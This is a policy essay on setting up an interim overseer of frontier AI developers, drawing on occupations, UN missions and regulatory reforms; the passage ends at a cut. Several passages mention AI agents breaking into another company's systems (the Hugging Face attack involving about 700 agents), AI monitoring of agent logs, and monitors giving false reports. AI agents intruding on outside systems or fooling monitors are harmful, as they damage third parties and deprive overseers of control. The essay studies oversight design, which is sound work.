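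An occupied territory cannot move, whereas AI researchers can join a rival company within days and investors can move their money. A company could also shift some of its work abroad, although data centres full of scarce chips are harder to relocate. Strict oversight of one developer could therefore send people and money to another that officials know less about, which is a reason to apply the same basic duties to every frontier developer at once. Mobility also helps the overseer, which can hire people who know how these companies work from the inside.

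Knowledge of AI also goes out of date much faster than knowledge of a ministry did in occupied Japan. The occupation lasted almost seven years, and an official who spent the first two learning how a ministry worked could use that knowledge for the other five. California's computing threshold went out of date when o1-mini appeared. An interim overseer should probably put more effort into learning how a company makes decisions, such as who can delay a launch and who hears about a failed test, because these habits are likely to outlast any particular model.

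Unlike the overseers in these earlier cases, an overseer of AI companies may need the companies' own products to do its job. No team of officials can read the logs of hundreds of agents by hand, so they will probably use AI models to search for suspicious behaviour, and the best models come from the developers they are checking. It is as if the Americans in Tokyo had investigated a ministry using only interpreters trained and paid by that ministry. Officials could use one company's model to check another's, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, even if it is less capable. They would still need people to check a sample of the results. They should also make sure that ordering a model offline would not disable their own tools.

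An overseer with six or seven AI developers has an advantage over the UN in Kosovo, because it can ask all of them the same question and compare the answers. The UN could not see how a policy it used in Kosovo would have worked in a second, similar territory. If five companies report several failed safeguards a month and the sixth reports none, officials know to look at the sixth first.

New regulatory agencies resemble transitional oversight of AI companies more closely than occupations do in several ways. They work under statutes, courts review their orders, and their staff can leave for better-paid jobs in the industry. When the Securities and Exchange Commission began work in 1934, it had to regulate stock exchanges that stayed in private hands and were run by people who understood the business far better than it did. The history of such agencies is therefore more useful for questions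 about inspection and staffing. Occupations and UN missions are better evidence on handing over power, because the people running them were supposed to leave, whereas legislatures usually create agencies to last.

### Which lessons survive

Some of the best-known findings have no sensible equivalent in AI. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins 2003) found that the missions with the fewest troops relative to population suffered the most combat deaths. This doesn't mean an AI regulator should start with overwhelming force, because large forces seem to have helped by deterring armed resistance, and AI companies resist with lawsuits, delays and incomplete answers. More inspectors may well help, but for other reasons.

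The lesson from Japan and Cambodia is more useful because it concerns an overseer's dependence on the people it oversees rather than war. An overseer with complete legal authority can still have little control if it learns about an organisation only from its managers. It needs information that the managers did not choose to give it. It should also judge its work by what changes inside the company, since it can receive more reports while the company carries on as before.

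RAND's finding about patronage networks probably also applies to AI developers, though this is less certain because developers earn their money from customers, whereas these networks took much of theirs from the state. But people in both have reason to accept changes that leave their main source of power alone and to resist those that don't. The Accord fits this pattern because it includes new auditors but no promise to pause. Officials should therefore be careful about assuming that companies that cooperate early will also accept the first order that prevents a launch.

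The evidence on consent supports seeking developers' agreement without relying on goodwill alone. Bosnia's leaders agreed to peace under pressure, and it has lasted. A developer that agrees to oversight because Congress might otherwise pass a harsher law may still keep its word, particularly if the terms are clear and its rivals have accepted them too. But officials cannot infer from Bosnia that the agreement would hold if the pressure disappeared, because international supervision there continued for decades.

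Caplan and Chesterman's criticism needs the least adjustment to apply to AI oversight, because it concerns any officials who have wide discretion and are hard to challenge, with or without a military occupation. Even a temporary body needs safeguards, since it may last for decades. The office of High Representative in Bosnia still existed more than 25 years after the Dayton agreement. Congress should include rights of appeal and public reporting requirements from the start, before officials get used to working without them.

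## Does planning before authority begins improve the result?

An overseer can have appeals and public reporting in place on its first day only if somebody designs them beforehand. Supporters of early planning say it saves time when officials have the least of it. In its first weeks, a new authority must find offices, obtain security clearances and agree on who may sign an order, while the companies continue to operate as usual. Sceptics reply that planners don't yet know the organisations they will oversee. They may build a detailed scheme on a wrong guess, then defend it because of the work they put into it.

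Suppose a plan saves 30 days if its main assumption is right and loses 15 days if it is wrong, because officials follow the plan and then have to undo the results. The plan saves time on average if the assumption has more than a one in three chance of being right. If officials can spot the mistake and recover in 5 days, any chance above one in seven is enough. The value of a plan therefore depends on how quickly an authority can drop it, as well as on how well the planners guessed.

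### Three years of preparation for Germany

The US Army prepared for military government before it had any territory to govern. It published a manual on the subject in July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. In May 1942 it opened a School of Military Government at the University of Virginia, and in March 1943 the War Department created a Civil Affairs Division to direct the work from Washington. President Roosevelt thought governing civilians was mainly a job for civilians, but he gave the planning to the Army that November because the civilian agencies weren't ready.

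In *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany, 1944-1946*, an official Army history, Ziemke (1975) judges that these early steps were in some ways more significant than the later plans for the mission itself. The Army had recognised that it needed doctrine and trained people before it had territory to run. When V Corps reached Germany in September 1944, it already had a military government officer to post the first proclamations, according to *The Rhineland Campaign, 1944*, a chapter of the same history.

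The detailed plans did much worse. According to HistoryNet, planners had confidently expected to take over a zone with a working civil government, but German local and state government collapsed as the Allies advanced. Officers had to throw out many of the specifics in the occupation manual. Three million hungry slave labourers in the American zone also overwhelmed the existing relief organisations.

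The planning also did not settle what the occupation was for. Officers learned at the school how to run a town, but only the president could decide how prosperous it should become. In 1944 Army officers drafted a handbook that would have had them restore German administration and get the economy working. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, who wanted to dismantle German heavy industry, brought the draft to Roosevelt, who thought it far too lenient. Under the directive that followed, JCS 1067, the military governor was not to rehabilitate the economy beyond what was necessary to prevent disease and unrest. The directive stayed in force until July 1947.

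### Eight weeks of preparation for Iraq

American officials did a great deal of planning for Iraq, but often in groups that didn't know about one another. SIGIR's *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, describes several studies that might have helped:

- The State Department's Future of Iraq Project brought some 200 Iraqi exiles together with government and international experts. Its reports ran to more than 1,000 pages and covered subjects from the courts to the electricity supply.
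- A team at the Army War College identified 135 tasks that soldiers and civilians would have to perform.
- Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his colleagues listed 29 possible catastrophes, including sectarian fighting and an American involvement lasting ten years.

The White House didn't want to be seen preparing to run Iraq while it was still negotiating. Rumsfeld ordered a postwar planning office in October 2002, then cancelled it within days. Departments also argued about who would be in charge, which one general estimated delayed them by two months. President Bush created the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA) on 20 January 2003, eight weeks before the invasion.

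Jay Garner, the retired general who led the Pentagon's postwar office for Iraq, began without staff, desks or telephones. The Pentagon's planning unit never gave him its papers. He learned about the Future of Iraq Project only a month before the war, when he noticed its director, Thomas Warrick, asking good questions at a conference. Garner recruited Warrick immediately, but Rumsfeld later made Garner remove him. Timothy Carney, a former ambassador who served under Garner, told The Foreign Service Journal (2004) that the office had almost no specialists on the Arab world when it reached Baghdad.

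The conference was a two-day rehearsal and the first meeting of all the military and civilian agencies involved. It exposed the main weakness. According to the official notes, there were too few troops to secure the major cities, and much of the country might descend into chaos. A Justice Department official proposed sending 5,000 international police advisers, but nobody planned their deployment. With a month left, it was probably too late to assemble such a force anyway.

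After the invasion, Iraqis looted and burned the ministries that ORHA had planned to run, according to the blog Musings on Iraq (2009), which summarises the inspector general's account. In May, the Coalition Provisional Authority replaced ORHA. Within two weeks of arriving, its administrator, Paul Bremer, ordered a broad purge of members of Saddam Hussein's party and dissolved the army. These orders reversed two decisions Bush had made about ten weeks earlier, in March, when he approved a light purge and a plan to use Iraqi soldiers as a construction force.

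| | Germany | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Time between setting up the main school or office and taking control | Three years | About three months |
| Staff | Officers with training in military government | A team that Garner assembled in weeks |
| Mistaken assumption | German civil government would still work | Iraqi ministries would still work |
| Question left open | How far to restore the economy | Who would govern, and for how long |

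Planners in both cases made nearly the same mistaken assumption, which supports the sceptics. But when it failed in Germany, the Army still had officers who had spent months learning how to run a town, while Garner's team in Iraq had little to fall back on.

### What else could explain the different results

Germany was easier because of its industrial economy and total defeat, and SIGIR points out that it also had a homogeneous population and an established bureaucracy. In Iraq, the standing war plan called for half a million troops, but the commander, General Tommy Franks, eventually recommended only 160,000 combat soldiers. More planning by Garner's office would not have provided more soldiers to guard the ministries.

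Planning may also be a sign of commitment rather than a cause of success. A government willing to train officers for three years is probably also willing to pay for a long occupation. When Garner told Rumsfeld that reconstruction would cost billions of dollars, Rumsfeld replied that Garner was "sadly mistaken" if he expected to spend even one billion, though the United States later appropriated nearly $50 billion.

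Comparing plans within Iraq avoids some of these problems, because the country, the war and the president were the same. In September 2002, the US Treasury began planning how to protect Iraq's currency and get its banks and finance ministry working. It had very little information, since the International Monetary Fund hadn't done a technical analysis of the economy for twenty years. But the task was narrow, one department was responsible, and $1.9 billion in frozen Iraqi assets was available for salaries and other costs. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) judges that the plan succeeded in the chaos after Saddam fell.

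For roads, by contrast, an official at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had four hours to estimate how many miles the Americans would reopen or repair. He went to the agency's library and made his best guess, which went straight into the official plan as a target of about 2,200 kilometres. Sceptics fear this kind of planning because a guess looks more reliable once it is in an official plan.

These examples suggest that planning helps most when one body owns the task and has money to carry it out. Henderson (2005), in *The Coalition Provisional Authority's Experience with Economic Reconstruction in Iraq*, similarly attributes the success of some projects to their top-priority status, streamlined funding, use of existing Iraqi capacity, and freedom from disruption by violence. But paying civil servants is easier than keeping order in a city of millions, so the Treasury's success doesn't show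 that the same method would have worked for security.

The sources are also biased. The Army published Ziemke's history of its own work, and many of the officials SIGIR interviewed had reason to blame another department. The finding that plans failed in Germany is more convincing because it comes from accounts otherwise favourable to the occupation.

### Two British regulators that started early

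In 2010, the British government decided to replace the Financial Services Authority (FSA) with two regulators, one for the soundness of banks and insurers and one for how firms treat customers. The FSA rehearsed the change by splitting its supervisors into two groups in April 2012, although Parliament didn't pass the law until that December. The groups worked separately under the old legal powers until April 2013, when they became parts of the new Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority.

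This gave staff a year to find practical problems, such as two teams asking a bank for the same figures, while a single management could still fix them. The FSA was reorganising itself, though, so its planners had the unusual advantage of already knowing the staff, the files and most of the firms. The case shows that an agency can practise a new structure before the law changes, but it offers little evidence about planning for an unfamiliar industry.

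The British government confirmed in December 2020 that Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce a planned law on online safety, and the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023. In the meantime, Ofcom hired specialists, published a timetable and regulated video-sharing platforms based in Britain under a narrower law, which gave its staff practice regulating real companies. Ofcom published its first draft codes on illegal content two weeks after the Act passed.

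Even so, the duties on illegal content didn't become enforceable until March 2025, almost 17 months after the Act passed. Ofcom still had to consult on the codes, revise them and put them before Parliament. Preparation probably saved it many months of drafting and hiring, but couldn't remove steps the law required. An American agency would also have to consult the public before making most binding rules, so Congress should allow for that time when it sets start dates.

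### Plans for an American overseer

The Super Intelligence Force is due in February 2027 to recommend a role for the federal government. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion and says the group will consider what steps Congress might take, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

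The Future of Iraq Project is a warning for the task force. Warrick briefed senior officials shortly before the invasion but didn't ask them to decide anything. The task force's report will be more useful if it specifies who must do what, by when and with whose money. It could say, for example, which official takes the call when a developer's agents break into another company at three in the morning.

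The Justice Department has already begun some of this work under its existing powers. Bracewell describes an October memorandum that assigns the department's own AI task force to write guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating companies' compliance. It also makes that group the department's main point of contact with Clayton's task force. Having one main contact should help avoid the kind of confusion that arose in early 2003, when the Pentagon had two rival organisations preparing to run postwar Iraq.

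Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, offer more specific advice. They were responding to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by industry. The model is FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. The three authors, two of whom used to be government AI officials, want the founders to settle several matters before such a body opens:

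- **Money.** No AI company should pay for writing the standards, though companies could fund shared testing tools.
- **Access.** Each company's funding and access to its models, including internal ones, should be in the same multiyear agreement, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either.
- **Secrecy.** Officials should decide which kinds of finding will be public, confidential to the developer or classified before the first classified finding arrives.

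They would leave the tests open to revision, because the science of measuring frontier models is immature. The body should say that its early evaluations are provisional. This division is sensible because companies and agencies will defend arrangements over money and secrecy once they benefit from them, whereas testers can replace a bad test fairly easily.

The advice could rest on a wrong assumption, since the leading bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead. The rules on secrecy and access would be useful there too, but the rule on funding would matter less for a taxpayer-funded agency.

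### Preparing for the new Congress

Congress can start learning about developers in January without the president's signature. Wiblin wants committees to question company staff under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. He would also put money for CAISSI into a bill that the president would find hard to veto. Hearings would partly address the sceptics' concerns, because legislators would learn how the companies work before finishing a law.

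Wiblin also argues for drafting strong legislation before the next disaster. He expects a shock to bring in many legislators who know little about AI, when voters may want to punish the companies. Haste may explain why the AI Kill Switch Act left out incidents like the one that prompted it, and a draft written in a calmer period might have avoided the mistake. But a bill left unused for a year can go out of date, so its drafters would need to check it against each new incident.

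Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen members have joined a new AI caucus that plans to assess incidents quickly and advise Congress. The caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will need an agreement with a committee that can.

### What officials could prepare without new powers

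Officials could begin by drafting orders under existing law. Each draft would state the legal power it relies on, the evidence required, how long the order lasts and how a company can object, with blanks for the facts of the case. Officials should show the drafts to developers' engineers. An engineer who saw a draft of the June directive on foreign nationals might have warned within an afternoon that Anthropic would have to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

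Staff lists are useful only if the people on them can come. Bush authorised agencies to lend staff to ORHA but didn't compel them to, and few did. An AI overseer could get other agencies to sign agreements now on which people they would release and how soon. It could also start security clearances, which can take months.

Secure rooms and computers also take time to set up. ORHA asked for military communications but didn't get them, so its staff had to use commercial internet connections and personal email accounts. They couldn't exchange classified information with war planners in Kuwait or officials in Washington. Officials investigating a dangerous model would need somewhere to examine its records without exposing them to spies, and should test the equipment before they need it.

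Exercises can then show whether the orders, people and equipment work together. Officials could replay the Hugging Face attack with its first signs appearing on a Saturday, and measure how long it takes to identify the developer and agree on a request to stop. They should hold the exercise months before any new powers begin, and include people who can change budgets and staffing. At Garner's rehearsal, several military officers had instructions limiting how far they could cooperate.

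None of this requires developers to obey a new rule, though they would have to volunteer their engineers' time. The main danger is that officials prepare only for a repeat of the last incident. Some exercises should therefore make the plan fail on purpose, for instance by having the developer's monitoring system give false reports.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Exercises could also test whether planning helps, because officials can run far more of them than there are real emergencies. They might write 20 realistic incidents, choose ten at random, and prepare draft orders and contact lists for those ten. Teams that had not seen the incidents would then work through all 20. Observers would record how long each team took to produce a usable order and how many serious mistakes it made.

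A few incidents in each half should contradict an assumption planners often make. If preparation made teams faster in ordinary incidents but slower to notice a false assumption, the sceptics would be partly right, and officials could weigh the time saved against the risk. If prepared teams did better in both kinds of incident, their objection would be much weaker.

Results from exercises may not carry over to a real crisis, when companies have money at stake and ministers are putting pressure on officials. An overseer could therefore record its main assumptions before its powers begin and ask an independent auditor, a year later, which ones were right and which orders officials had to reverse. Comparing states that prepared for different lengths of time would also help, if their budgets and legal powers were similar. Otherwise, the states that planned longest might do better only because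 they had more money.

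## Should legal powers come before the capacity to use them?

Good preparation can shorten the time a new overseer needs to get ready, but legislators must still decide whether to grant its legal powers while it is hiring or wait until it has the people and tests to use them well. Economists argued over a similar choice in the early 1990s, when governments in Eastern Europe had to free prices, sell state companies and write commercial law. Some advisers wanted to make these changes all at once, an approach known as the "big bang", while gradualists wanted to make them in stages.

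### The value of being able to undo a reform

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) uses a mathematical model to compare the two approaches. In the model, people don't know beforehand how well the reforms will work or whether they themselves will gain or lose. If a government starts with one reform, everybody can learn how the rest are likely to turn out. If the results are bad, the government can undo that reform more easily than it could undo many. Voters who would reject the whole programme may therefore accept a first step.

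Dewatripont and Roland advise governments to begin with reforms that create supporters for later ones. An AI law might begin by requiring outside audits, because the auditors would then have a reason to lobby for broader ones. They also argue that a staged programme may lead investors to commit more money, since investors have less to gain by waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that this investment can make a reform harder to reverse, so a staged reform can start as an experiment and become permanent once people depend on it.

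An example with invented numbers shows the value of being able to reverse a rule. Suppose a new safety rule is equally likely to be good or bad. A good rule brings a net gain of 10 units a year, a bad one brings a net loss of 12, and either would last five years. If nobody can change the rule, its expected value is minus 5 (half of 50, minus half of 60). If officials learn after a year that the rule is bad and can end it with a one-time loss of 3, the total loss from a bad rule falls to 15, and the expected value rises to plus 17.5 (half of 50, minus half of 15).

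The result depends on how quickly officials notice and act:

| When officials end a bad rule | Expected value of adopting the rule |
|---|---|
| After one year | 17.5 |
| After two years | 11.5 |
| After three years | 5.5 |
| After four years | −0.5 |
| Never | −5 |

Capacity therefore matters even for a rule that is easy to repeal, because somebody has to find out that the rule is bad. The legislature must also be willing to repeal it. If Congress might repeal a bad rule after one year but would otherwise leave it in place for all five years, the rule is worth adopting only if the chance of repeal is above 22 per cent. Congress passes so few laws that this condition is hard to meet.

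The government could instead study the question for a year and adopt the rule only if it looks good. A good rule would then bring 10 units a year for four years, so waiting is worth 20 (half of 40). That is slightly better than the 17.5 from acting now, because a bad rule never takes effect. But during the year of waiting, people may suffer further harm that either version of the rule would have prevented. If this harm exceeds 2.5 units, acting now is better, provided officials can end a bad rule after a year. If they can't, the harm has to exceed 25 units.

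This comparison assumes that a year of study would reveal whether the rule is good. If officials can find that out only by trying the rule, they learn nothing from a year's delay, and the delay reduces the value of the trial from 17.5 to 12.5. Much of the disagreement over early powers for AI overseers is about this assumption. Officials can study published papers on model testing without any new power, but they probably have to carry out an inspection to learn how developers respond to one.

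### The case for moving at once

In *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, Roland explains why some reformers preferred speed. When opposition is briefly weak, a government that moves quickly can make changes that its successor will struggle to undo. Gradualists also wanted their reforms to last, but hoped to win new supporters at each stage.

Speed and reversibility conflict here. Making it easy for officials to end a bad rule also makes it easy for them to end a good one that companies dislike. A legislator who expects companies to lobby hard against any AI law may reasonably accept a little less flexibility in return for a law that survives. The numbers above are a reason for caution about giving up flexibility, since the same rule is worth 22.5 units more when officials can end a bad version after a year.

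The risk of deadlock is another reason to make changes all at once. In *Economic Reforms and Political Constraints*, Martinelli and Tommasi (1995) model a country where powerful groups can veto reforms and the government cannot bind itself to keep its promises. Suppose the government needs two such groups to give up a privilege each. If it asks one to go first, that group refuses, because the other could later veto its own loss. A package that takes something from both at once may be the only reform that can pass, even if it is costly. Martinelli and Tommasi offer the model as an explanation of why several Latin American countries chose radical reform.

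The two privileges have a rough equivalent in American AI law. Developers want a single federal law in place of different state laws, and safety campaigners want binding duties. If Congress overrides the state laws first and promises federal duties later, developers will have less reason to support those duties. In her analysis of OpenAI's plan, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress can override state laws immediately, but the tests and standards meant to replace them could take years to develop. In the meantime, neither the states nor the federal government would have a working system. Congress could avoid this by leaving state laws in force until the federal replacement is operating.

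Moving quickly can also put power in the wrong hands. Tornell considers governments that have a brief opportunity to privatise and must do it hastily or not at all. He thinks the right choice is unclear for very large state firms, because selling them before legal reforms may replace bureaucrats with "private mafias" that extract money from the state. *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, a simulation of growth in transition countries, finds that even a fairly small chance of having to reverse a reform favours gradualism. Legislators should expect to reverse some technical rules for AI, which is a reason to introduce those rules in stages. It is a weaker reason to delay a basic duty such as reporting a break-in, because they are less likely to regret imposing it.

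### Evidence from telephone and electricity companies

These models can show that an argument is consistent, but not how often real governments face the situation it describes. Some evidence comes from countries that sold state telephone and electricity companies. Many of them had to decide whether to set up a regulator before or after the sale.

*Does sequencing matter?* (Wallsten, 2002) compared countries that established a separate regulator before selling their main telephone company with countries that did not. The data covered 197 countries from 1985 to 1999, according to a later study of electricity. Where the regulator came first, investment was higher and more people had fixed and mobile phones. Investors also paid more for the companies, which Wallsten thinks may be because buyers want a discount when they don't know what the rules will be.

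Wallsten's result suggests that investors may prefer a clear regulator to an uncertain future, although AI companies often warn that regulation will drive investment away. But telephone companies differ from AI developers because a telephone regulator often decides what prices a company may charge, so a buyer cannot value the company without some idea of what the regulator will do. Investors in AI developers have put in vast sums without knowing what the law will require.

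Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries*, studied 25 countries from 1985 to 2001. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries, such as geography, would not distort the result. They also allowed for income, urbanisation, industry and economic freedom. Their model then estimated the extra change linked to having a regulator, or competition between generators, in place before privatisation. Converted into percentages, the estimates are:

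| Measure | Regulator before privatisation | Competition before privatisation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated per person | 6.4% higher | 6.0% higher |
| Generating capacity per person | 4.5% higher | 4.7% higher |
| Electricity generated per unit of capacity | 4.1% higher, but not statistically significant | 5.0% higher |
| Electricity generated per employee | No clear effect | No clear effect |

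The result for electricity per unit of capacity became significant when Zhang and colleagues allowed a year for the regulator to have an effect. The figures for competition were significant only at the 10 per cent level. Neither a regulator nor privatisation made a measurable difference on its own, so the order of the reforms seemed to matter more than either one.

### Why the studies don't prove cause

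Governments chose when to reform, and their reasons may also explain the results. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a government that sells its worst power stations quickly to get rid of them. It might sell better ones slowly, which would leave time to set up a regulator first. The better stations would then do well after the sale, and the regulator would seem to be the cause. A government might also become more competent over the period, which would lead it to choose a sensible order and to run its economy better. Comparing a country with itself over time doesn't rule out that explanation. The same problem applies to Wallsten's telephone results.

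The electricity result also depends on few countries. According to the dates the paper lists, the regulator clearly came before privatisation in eight of the 25. Two of those eight, Nicaragua and South Africa, privatised only in 2001, the last year of the data. Seven of the eight are in Latin America, so anything else that improved electricity supply there in the 1990s could look like an effect of the order of reforms.

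Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, tried to account for the fact that countries choose the order of their reforms. They studied 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010, used political, institutional and economic conditions to predict the order each country would choose, and then estimated the effect of the predicted order instead of the actual one. This method requires that those conditions affect telephone services only through the order of reforms, which is hard to believe, since a country with a better economy will probably have better telephone services anyway. They found that creating a regulator before privatisation was linked to better access to telephones, as in Wallsten's study, but also to higher fixed-line prices.

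We can learn even less about capacity from these studies. Zhang and colleagues counted a country as having a regulator if it claimed to have an agency outside the direct control of a ministry, so an agency with four staff would count the same as one with 400 experts. The World Bank's *Rethinking Power Sector Reform* reports that developing countries widely adopted electricity regulation, but that practice often falls well short of theory. The evidence modestly supports setting up an institution before a major change in an industry, but it doesn't show whether an agency with strong powers and few staff does better than one with weak powers and many staff.

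For AI, it is also too late to follow the successful order exactly. Frontier developers were private and powerful before any government thought of creating a regulator for them. Officials can still try to have one in place before the next major change, such as AI systems taking over most AI research.

### Giving a new body too much to do

Giving an agency tasks that it isn't yet strong enough to carry out may make it less capable over time. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews (2013), who study government in developing countries, make this argument in *Looking Like a State* and call the problem "premature load bearing". They also describe governments that copy the outward form of successful institutions, such as their laws and organisation charts, without being able to do what those institutions do. Donors and ministers can then point to a new agency as progress while little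 changes.

Suppose the law requires an AI testing centre to test every model, but the centre has ten evaluators and enough work for forty. Its staff might shorten each test and accept developers' own summaries. New employees would learn to do the same. By the time Congress paid for thirty more evaluators, their managers would have spent years treating a quick look at a company's summary as an evaluation.

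Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews draw mostly on poorer countries, where donors often press governments to copy foreign institutions. The United States is far richer and has functioning courts, so the danger is probably smaller there. But Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's plan, which would have the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate models, write standards, certify private assessors, coordinate with other agencies and countries, and develop ways to measure AI's progress in improving itself. These tasks aren't especially expensive, but the science behind each is immature and they all need the same scarce experts. Khan points out that new agencies often underdeliver when they try to build several capabilities at once.

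OpenAI's plan says that the centre should take on new responsibilities gradually, with enough people and money for each. This is good advice, but it is hard to decide when the centre is ready for compulsory tests. The plan sets no date, and an underfunded centre might never be ready.

### Waiting for conditions that never arrive

Thomas Carothers, a democracy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, criticises this kind of postponement in *How Democracies Emerge* (2007). He was replying to writers who wanted countries to build the rule of law and a capable state before holding competitive elections. He argues that an autocrat has little reason to build independent courts and honest agencies, because they would limit his power, so a country that postpones elections until he builds them may wait indefinitely.

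Carothers proposes a gradualism that begins real political competition now and extends it in steps, instead of putting it off until other reforms are complete. He doesn't call for every country to hold full elections immediately, and he accepts that a country whose state has collapsed needs some basic order first.

His argument about motives applies quite well to AI. Developers may benefit from a weak overseer, and a president who opposes regulation has little reason to build a strong one. If binding powers have to wait until the overseer is ready, opponents can delay them by keeping its budget small. A legal duty makes that harder, because officials can tell Congress exactly which inspections they missed for lack of staff. Skilled people may also prefer to join an agency that can act on what they find.

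Legal powers don't guarantee funding, though. The export-control bureau already has strong powers, yet Ball considers it underfunded. So Carothers may be right that waiting for capacity can become an excuse, and Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews may also be right that early duties can overwhelm an agency. Both concerns support giving the overseer a few powers early, chosen because a small staff can use them, and setting dates for the rest.

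### When the current laws take effect

Governments that have legislated on frontier AI have mostly separated a law's passage from its full effect:

| Law | Main duties on developers | When they start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models and, for the most powerful, assess risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 for new models, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
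| New York's RAISE Act | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | Registration from November 2026; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's Senate Bill 315 | Undergo independent audits | 2028 |

The EU imposed duties on developers a year before it let the AI Office fine them for breaches. This order suits a new overseer because its staff can read companies' documents and ask questions before they have to defend a penalty in court. But for that year, a careless company risked little from the Office by doing the minimum. The attack on Hugging Face happened three weeks before the Office's enforcement powers began. Whether or not the Act covered the unreleased model involved, the timing shows that serious incidents can happen while a law is still coming into force.

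New York made its AI office easier to build by placing it inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will have to learn about frontier models, but it can borrow lawyers, investigators and procedures from the department. Illinois has chosen to delay audits, which gives auditors time to develop methods and hire people. The delay will help only if they do so before 2028, and they may not invest much until companies are ready to pay.

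### A release check with a deadline

The effect of too little capacity is clearest in OpenAI's proposal, which lets a developer release a model if the testing centre misses its deadline. Khan points out that this makes the check weakest when the centre is most overloaded. That may be when several companies are racing to release powerful models.

Suppose the law requires the centre to test every submitted model within 30 days, but the centre can complete only two evaluations a month. If four developers submit models on the same day, two of those models will reach the public without a finished test. A developer that expects an embarrassing result might choose to submit in a busy month.

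Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead lead, by default, to an extension of limited length. In this example, an extra 30 days would let the centre finish the other two tests if no new models arrived. If developers kept submitting four models a month, the backlog would grow by two every month and the extension would only postpone the problem. Officials could test the riskiest models first, but they would still need enough staff to test all the models submitted in a normal month.

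More money would help, although it wouldn't bring in experts immediately. An early House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for the centre. Khan thinks that computing power for tests would limit the centre less at that level than a shortage of secure systems for classified work and of experts, whom AI companies also want to hire. Congress could therefore estimate how many tests the centre can do before setting the deadline, and require the centre to publish how many it doesn't finish on time.

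### How far AI moves during a legal delay

AI can advance a great deal in a year, which is little time to build an agency. METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

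If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If a model could handle a two-day task when the EU's duties began, its successor could handle a task of 16 working days when enforcement powers began a year later. With a doubling time of 89 days, the growth over that year would be about 17-fold. Over SAFE's 18-month delay, task length would grow about 23-fold even at the slower, four-month rate. These projections assume that the trend continues, and it could slow down.

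Legislators can also add to a delay without meaning to. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. Applying the four-month doubling time to those four years gives about 4,000-fold growth. Nobody should take that figure literally, but it suggests that a four-year argument over definitions would be much too slow for AI.

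Task length leaves out much of what an overseer needs to know. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, where a computer can often check the answer. They don't measure whether a model can do the physical work of making a pathogen, whether it will disobey instructions, or how well a company's safeguards work. Task length also doesn't measure harm, since a one-hour break-in can do more damage than a month of ordinary programming. The measure covers one system at a time, while the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents. METR said in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure task lengths beyond about 16 hours, so the pace of improvement among the newest models is uncertain.

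As AI systems complete longer tasks, some laws will become obsolete faster than others. A duty to report a break-in works whether the AI system took an hour or a month to plan the break-in. Technical tests become outdated sooner, because a test that challenges today's models may be too easy for next year's. The pace of AI is therefore a good reason to introduce reporting duties quickly, but not to write detailed tests into law before anyone knows how long they will remain useful.

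### Powers that need the least capacity

Khan's analysis helps identify disclosure and whistleblower protection as tasks a small overseer could handle first. Companies already publish safety frameworks, and Congress could copy disclosure formats from California and the EU. It can also model whistleblower protection on existing financial laws. Neither task requires the government to develop new ways to test models, though officials would still need to check what companies leave out.

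Incident reporting requires a definition of an incident, and the cyber law stalled over that definition. Congress could start with a narrow one, such as any case in which a developer's AI system enters an outside computer without permission. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and officials could add less obvious incidents later. The centre might receive a few dozen reports a year, which a small team could read properly. The reports would also help its staff decide which tests to develop next.

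Compulsory pre-release testing should start later, because it needs the most skilled people and does the most damage if the centre does it badly. To prevent indefinite delay, Congress could set a start date and require an independent review of the centre's readiness six months before it. If the centre wasn't ready, testing could begin with only the one or two most capable models, and the reviewers would have to say publicly what the centre lacked.

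## Who should staff the overseer, and how far can it use insiders?

If an AI testing centre isn't ready on time, its main shortage will probably be staff. Most people who know how a frontier developer trains and tests its models have worked for one, and some still own shares in their former employer or hope to return. Outsiders have fewer reasons to be lenient, but they may not understand what they are inspecting.

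Suppose a former developer employee would find 80 per cent of the serious faults in a model, and an outsider would find 40 per cent and report them all. The former employee is more useful as long as she reports more than half of what she finds. Most people would probably report far more than that, so excluding insiders would leave more serious faults unreported. But if she did keep quiet about a fault, the outsider might never notice.

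### Excluding insiders in Germany and Iraq

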